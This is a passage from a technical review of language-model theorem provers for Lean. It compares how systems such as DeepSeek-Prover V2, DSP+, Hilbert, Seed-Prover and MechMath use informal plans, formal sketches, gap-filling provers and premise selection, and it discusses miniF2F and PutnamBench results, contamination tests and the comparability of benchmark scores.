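V2 also has a direct mode, which writes the proof without a plan or sketch. At 8,192 attempts per problem, the large model scored 78.3% in this mode, 10.6 points lower than with reasoning. A reasoning attempt is about nine times as long, but length alone does not explain the gap. Based on the average lengths in the paper, 32 reasoning attempts use roughly 216,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, yet they solved more problems than 8,192 direct attempts, which use about 6.2 million. This is good evidence for planning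 before proving, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the sketch, the informal reasoning around it, or the reinforcement learning, which targeted the reasoning mode. Reasoning did not always help. On PutnamBench, the 7-billion-parameter version of V2 solved 23 problems in direct mode and 11 with reasoning.

Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) published *Kimina-Prover Preview* in the same month as V2. They also trained a model to reason informally before and while writing Lean, but they prepared their examples in the opposite direction, starting from complete formal proofs with informal counterparts and having a general model reconstruct the thinking in between. *Kimina-Prover Preview* reached 80.7% with 8,192 attempts, against V2's 88.9%. Its largest model was much smaller, with 72 billion parameters, but V2 also led between the two 7-billion-parameter versions, by 75.6% to 63.1%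 with 32 attempts. This lead would be expected if training on sketches helped, but the base models and the rest of the training data also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same people in different teams

Several researchers worked on more than one of these provers. Wenda Li co-authored Thor, DSP and DeepSeek-Prover V1. Huajian Xin, the second author of LEGO-Prover, was the first author of V1, a joint first author of V1.5 and a co-author of V2, and later contributed to ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Haiming Wang, the first author of LEGO-Prover, was also listed first on Kimina-Prover.

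Shared authors make it likely that a team knew of an earlier method, but they don't establish that the team used it. For example, *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes and proves lemmas before the main theorem and stores them in a pool for later attempts to use. This sounds like LEGO-Prover, and Xin worked on both, but the paper does not cite LEGO-Prover. Seed-Prover also keeps a separate pool for each problem, whereas LEGO-Prover had one library for all problems.

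Chen and colleagues cite DSP to disagree with its assumption that somebody can solve the problem informally at the outset. In its most compute-intensive setting, Seed-Prover starts by proposing thousands of conjectures about the problem, without committing to any approach, and tries to prove or disprove each one. For an equation about an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function is one-to-one or always increasing. After days of computing, the system gives the most promising proved facts to the prover to use in the main proof.

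ByteDance later moved closer to DSP again. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) includes a model trained specifically to turn natural-language proofs into Lean sketches.

### The end of miniF2F as a yardstick

In July 2025 the Kimina team raised the record on the miniF2F test set to 92.2%, using a search that continues reinforcement learning during the test. In the same month Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems (99.6%), failing only on an algebra question from the 2007 IMO shortlist. Some of the hardest problems it solved were ordinary American school-competition questions that are fairly easy on paper but awkward to express in Lean, for instance because they involve counting the roots of a polynomial. By then the benchmark was partly measuring skill with Lean's library.

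Systems that score less than 99.6% still have room to improve, and researchers still report miniF2F results. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, for example, present a 32-billion-parameter prover that scores 93.0%. (Wenda Li is a co-author here too.) This was the best result for an openly available model, two problems ahead of the previous one. Differences of that size mean little when the conditions vary as much as they do here:

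| System | Date | Score on a smaller budget | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover V1 | May 2024 | 46.3% (64 attempts) | 50.0% (65,536 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover V1.5 | August 2024 | 51.6% (128 attempts) | 63.5% (tree search) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 68.9% (32 attempts) | 80.7% (8,192 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover V2 | April 2025 | 82.4% (32 attempts) | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) |
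| Kimina-Prover | July 2025 | 84.0% (32 attempts) | 92.2% (training during the test) |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | | 99.6% (repeated revision) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | 89.8% (32 attempts) | 93.0% (2,048 attempts) |

In Seed-Prover, a single attempt can include several revisions of a proof. In the setting that uses the least compute, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each proof up to 8 to 16 times in response to Lean's error messages. Chen and colleagues count this as equivalent to 64 to 256 ordinary attempts. This setting proved a 2022 IMO problem that took 8,192 attempts without revision. The 99.6% result comes from a setting that uses more compute, in which the model also works separately on difficult lemmas.

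The problems have changed as well. Some of the original formal statements were wrong, and a prover cannot prove a false statement. The Kimina team corrected several of them, and DeepSeek adopted the corrected set for V2 and revised one more test problem. For the July release, the Kimina team used the version from V1.5 with some additional fixes, according to Bailey (2025) in *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread*. Each repaired problem can add 0.4 points to a score with no improvement in the prover. Thor and DSP were also tested in a different proof assistant, so the climb from 29.9% to 99.6% reflects real progress, but the scores are not directly comparable. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey led by Eric Jiang of UCLA, that formal provers in general are tested with different languages, libraries, budgets and ways of translating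 problems.

There is also the possibility that models have seen the problems, or close relatives of them, in training. To test for this, Leang and colleagues built MiniF2F-ALF from altered versions of the test problems. They used a language model to simplify, generalize or restate each problem, or to change its numbers and variables, and kept the two versions that differed most from each other, making 488 in all. All five provers they tested did worse on these than on the originals:

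| Prover | Original problems | Altered problems | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion parameters | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |

The losses are compatible with some memorization, but a generalized problem may also be harder. Leang and colleagues checked that the altered statements were well formed, but this does not guarantee that they are true, and any false ones would lower every score. The team had also trained its own provers on alterations of the same kind. These three provers are closer together on the altered problems (1.8 points apart) than on the original ones (3.7 points).

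The systems' scores differ much more on PutnamBench. Seed-Prover solved 331 of its 657 problems, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best openly available prover at the time, had solved 86 and DeepSeek-Prover V2 had solved 49.

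## DSP+, Hilbert and LeanHammer: who fills the gaps in Lean

DeepSeek-Prover V2 showed that DSP's sketches could work in Lean if a trained model filled the gaps. Earlier attempts to move DSP to Lean had relied on symbolic search instead, and they did badly. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two re-implementations that solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, whereas DSP had solved 39.3% in Isabelle with older language models.

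Cao and colleagues blame Aesop, the Lean tool that replaced Sledgehammer. Aesop applies a list of rules in order of priority and builds a tree of the resulting proof states. Unlike Sledgehammer, it doesn't pick facts from the library or call external provers. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the same sketch cannot run in both Isabelle and Lean.

### DSP+: the same three stages with newer models

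Cao's team, based at Microsoft Research, revived the method as DSP+ without training any model. Each stage uses a model that was already available:

1. **Draft.** QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, works on the problem from its formal statement. DSP+ discards the long reasoning and keeps a short list of steps, each a single equation.
2. **Sketch.** DeepSeek-V3 turns the steps into Lean claims with gaps. Beside each gap it names the earlier claims that the proof should use.
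3. **Prove.** BFS-Prover, a step prover with 7 billion parameters, proposes tactics inside Aesop's search.

Naming the claims to use for each gap is a small-scale form of premise selection. It helps because both Aesop and the step prover do worse when given many irrelevant facts. The sketch sometimes names the wrong claims, so DSP+ divides its search between using only the named claims and using everything available.

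DSP+ also repairs faulty sketches. If Lean rejects the statement of a claim, DSP+ removes the claim and the lines that depend on it. If the error is in a claim's proof, it puts a gap there instead. On average, DSP+ kept 84% of the lines in DeepSeek-V3's sketches. Dropping either the named claims or the error handling clearly lowered the score.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, DSP+ solved 79.5% of the miniF2F test set, or 80.7% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts. An ensemble of six model combinations reached 83.6%. Kimina-Prover Preview had also scored 80.7%, but it generated about 82 million tokens per problem, compared with 17 million for DSP+. DeepSeek-Prover V2 scored higher, at 88.9%. On PutnamBench, DSP+ solved only 24 of 644 problems.

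The most informative results come from changing one stage at a time, with 128 attempts per problem:

| Version of DSP+ | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 181 | 74.2% |
| No limits on the draft's format | 184 | 75.4% |
| No draft | 175 | 71.7% |
| Common tactics instead of the step prover | 116 | 47.5% |

In DSP+, the choice of gap-filling prover matters far more than the draft. DSP+ solved 65 fewer problems when 16 common tactics replaced the step prover, but only six fewer without the draft. DeepSeek-V3 can evidently plan a proof while writing the sketch, which Codex did less well. Using human informal proofs did not improve the overall result either.

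BFS-Prover, the step prover in DSP+, had solved 70.8% of the problems on its own, with a budget of up to 2.5 million proposed tactics for each. DSP+ solved more while using it for about 1,500 tactics per attempt, or under 200,000 in 128 attempts. The sketches therefore helped, though two much larger models had to write them. Even with common tactics alone, DSP+ beat the original DSP and its earlier Lean versions, so better planning also accounts for part of the progress.

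Unfilled gaps can reveal errors in the problem statement. Cao and colleagues found eight faulty statements in the miniF2F test set this way. In one, the equation log₂(log₁₆ *n*) = log₄(log₄ *n*) should imply that the digits of *n* add up to 13. DSP+ could not fill a gap that required log₄ *n* to be nonzero. Lean defines the logarithm of zero as zero, so *n* = 1 satisfies the equation and makes the theorem false.

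A later experiment suggests that sketches add little without a trained prover or feedback from Lean. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) first had two small general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, make five plain attempts at each miniF2F test problem, which left 69 and 95 problems unsolved, respectively. A method in the style of DSP+, which filled the gaps with fixed tactics and didn't show the model error messages, solved two and four of these. VERITAS, which continues from the correct part of a failed proof and shows the model Lean's error messages, solved 37 and 53. The imitation of DSP+ lacked a step prover, so the experiment didn't test DSP+ itself.

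### Hilbert: sketching the gaps

In DSP+, an attempt fails if one gap is too hard for the step prover. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) criticizes DSP and DSP+ for splitting a problem only once. Its system, developed at Apple and the University of California San Diego, can split a gap further.

Hilbert was designed to combine two kinds of model with opposite weaknesses. General reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench informally but wrote poor Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved 49.1% of miniF2F in Lean, even with 16,384 attempts per problem. The best openly available prover could write Lean but solved only 13% of PutnamBench.

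Hilbert has four components. The reasoner, a general model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes informal proofs and sketches. The prover, a model trained on Lean such as Goedel-Prover-V2, writes formal proofs. A retriever searches Mathlib, Lean's main library, for theorems by meaning, and Lean itself checks the results. They work together as follows:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the theorem.
2. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up useful theorems, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch.
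3. The reasoner restates each gap as a separate theorem. Lean checks that these theorems together would prove the original one.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each gap. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the claim is true and properly stated, and revises the sketch if it is not.
5. If the claim seems sound, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it.
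6. A gap that is still open goes back to step 2 as a new theorem. Hilbert allows five levels of splitting.

The check in step 4 addresses a weakness of DSP, where a false claim in the sketch ruined the attempt. Such claims are easy to write by accident in Lean, which, for example, defines 1 − 2 as 0 for natural numbers.

These are the results with Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover:

| System | miniF2F test set | PutnamBench |
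|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, larger budgets | 92.2% (8,192 attempts) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts) |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |

On PutnamBench, Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than five times as many problems as Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, and many more than the 331 Seed-Prover had solved. But the method needs a strong reasoner. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in place of Gemini, it did no better than the prover alone. Replacing the prover mattered less, as Hilbert still scored 98.4% on miniF2F with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover V2.

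Varambally and colleagues also varied the number of levels of splitting. On miniF2F, Hilbert scored about 75% with no splitting, 98.4% with up to two levels and 98.7% with three, so splitting a gap once more was nearly enough for school-competition problems. The comparison with no splitting overstates the effect of decomposition, because that version consists of only four attempts by the prover, while the others also have the reasoner, the retriever and a much larger budget.

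Retrieval mainly reduced the reasoner's output. Without it, the score fell from 99.2% to 97.9%, a difference of three problems, but the reasoner's average output on problems that needed splitting rose from 2.3 million to 4.0 million tokens. Finding the right library facts, the task Thor gave to Sledgehammer, still matters when a language model writes the proof.

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's Delta Prover, which also starts from DSP's approach but rewrites the whole sketch when gaps remain. Delta Prover solved 95.9% of miniF2F using only a general-purpose model.

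### LeanHammer brings a hammer to Lean

Lean had no general-purpose hammer until 2025, when Zhu, Clune and colleagues introduced LeanHammer in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*. Jiang and Sean Welleck, who had worked together on DSP, are among the paper's five authors. According to the paper, the earlier neural provers with a hammer, including Thor and DSP, all used Isabelle, where a hammer was easy to set up.

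LeanHammer works in four stages:

1. LeanPremise, a small neural network, picks facts by comparing vectors, much like the first stage of Magnushammer.
2. Aesop tries its built-in rules, then uses the top 32 facts as additional rules.
3. For goals that remain, a translator passes the goal and the top 16 facts to Zipperposition, an external prover.
4. A Lean tool called Duper rebuilds the proof from the facts that Zipperposition used.

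Earlier neural premise selectors for Lean learned to find the facts named explicitly in the next tactic. A hammer has to finish the proof, so Zhu and colleagues trained LeanPremise on all the facts used in a proof, including those that automated tactics use implicitly. LeanPremise can also select lemmas that users have just written in their own projects.

On held-out theorems from Mathlib, LeanHammer proved 16.9% without selected facts and 33.3% with facts chosen by LeanPremise, counting a theorem if any of four settings proved it. With MePo, an older rule-based selector from Sledgehammer, it proved 27.5%. When Zhu and colleagues supplied the facts from the human proof, it proved 43.0%. Better premise selection would therefore help, but most of the theorems would still go unproved. Some use features of Lean's logic that the translator cannot handle, and others need induction or arithmetic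 that the search tools do not support.

DSP+, Hilbert, Delta Prover and MechMath, a 2026 system, do not list LeanHammer among their tools. DSP+ appeared in the same month as LeanHammer, so its developers could hardly have used it. Zhu and colleagues present LeanHammer as groundwork for systems like DSP, but they did not test it as the gap-filling prover in one. The *LeanHammer* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, describes the tool as being at an early stage and its default server as intended for individual use, so anyone running it on thousands of gaps would need to host their own server.

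### What symbolic search can still do

Symbolic search in Lean has also improved without language models. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (Xu, 2026) presents ViaLean, which solved 122 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (50%) with no model. DeepSeek-Prover V1.5 had achieved the same score with 32 attempts per problem.

ViaLean stores the proof states it reaches in a graph. When two routes lead to the same state, it merges them and reuses what it has already proved there. It takes candidate steps in turn from nine kinds of reasoning, so rewriting, which can generate many candidates, cannot crowd out proof by contradiction. ViaLean looks a few steps ahead before choosing one. Xu gives a score only for the full system, so it is unclear which of these features helped most.

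The 50% is higher than the 47.5% that DSP+ scored with drafts, sketches and common tactics. The two systems ran under different conditions, but the comparison suggests that a better symbolic search could recover some of the score DSP+ lost without its step prover. Xu describes how a language model could work with ViaLean, but reports no results for the two together.

Xu's comparison table also complicates the explanation for DSP's poor start in Lean. Sledgehammer alone solved 10.4% of miniF2F in Isabelle, while *tidy*, an early Lean search tool, solved 18.0%, and Lean's newer *grind* tactic solves 32.4%. Sledgehammer may still be better at filling small gaps that depend on library facts, but these scores do not show that Isabelle's automation was stronger on competition problems in general.

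Acharya and colleagues report that automated symbolic tactics also completed many of the extra proofs in VERITAS, 12 of 37 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 25 of 53 with GPT-6 Luna. In 10 of those 12 cases and 17 of those 25, the tactics repaired or finished a rejected proof without another call to the model.

### Plans and sketches in the agents of 2026

Provers in 2026 are often agents, in which a general model repeatedly writes Lean, reads the errors and calls other tools. Their use of sketches varies. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on premise selection. Its tool finds Mathlib entries whose meaning matches a query, then follows links to the definitions and theorems those entries depend on. This can find useful facts that look nothing like the query.

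The agent writes a complete proof and revises it up to 32 times. In one mode, it first plans the proof in words and searches for facts to support each step. Xu and colleagues call this plan a proof sketch, but it has no formal claims or gaps, so it is closer to DSP's draft. They discuss Thor, DSP and Magnushammer as related work but don't present their agent as an extension of any of them.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved 94 of 210 problems without retrieval and 143 with it, a clear benefit. The benefit of planning before the first attempt is uncertain. Planning left the total at 143, but when the agent also kept a record of repeated failures, planning raised the total from 142 to 151, mostly because of graduate-level algebra problems.

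LeanPremise did poorly as a search tool for whole theorems. On 69 research-level theorems from Mathlib, its top 20 results covered 8.0% of the groups of facts needed, compared with 56.8% for the graph search. However, LeanPremise is a small model designed to help a hammer finish individual goals, while the graph search used a large language model to plan its queries.

*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps DSP's formal sketch but produces it later. It writes an informal proof, then a complete Lean proof, and makes a sketch only if several rounds of corrections fail. To make the sketch, it replaces the innermost faulty part of the proof with a gap and runs Lean again, since one error can cause many others further down. It repeats this until Lean accepts the sketch, then treats each gap as a new problem and splits it again if necessary.

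This is close to DSP+'s handling of faulty sketches and to Hilbert's repeated splitting. Qiu and colleagues compare their system with Hilbert, but credit another system, APOLLO, with the idea of replacing faulty parts with gaps. They cite neither DSP nor DSP+, so any influence from Jiang's work is at most indirect.

MechMath matched Hilbert's 99.2% on miniF2F with 512 model calls, compared with up to 11,300 for Hilbert, but MechMath used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both systems used that model on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, MechMath solved 11 and Hilbert solved one.

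Qiu and colleagues used the first four of those problems to test whether it helps to keep the sound parts of a failed proof, allowing 128 model calls per problem. Starting afresh after every failure solved none of them, and repeatedly correcting the whole proof solved three. MechMath, which keeps the sound parts, solved all four, and the fourth cost $20 instead of $56.

The informal proof also helped MechMath more than it helped DSP+. Without it, MechMath could not solve the second problem, and the fourth cost about twice as much and produced 44 separate theorems to prove instead of 10. But on the first problem, which was the easiest, leaving it out saved 31 cents.
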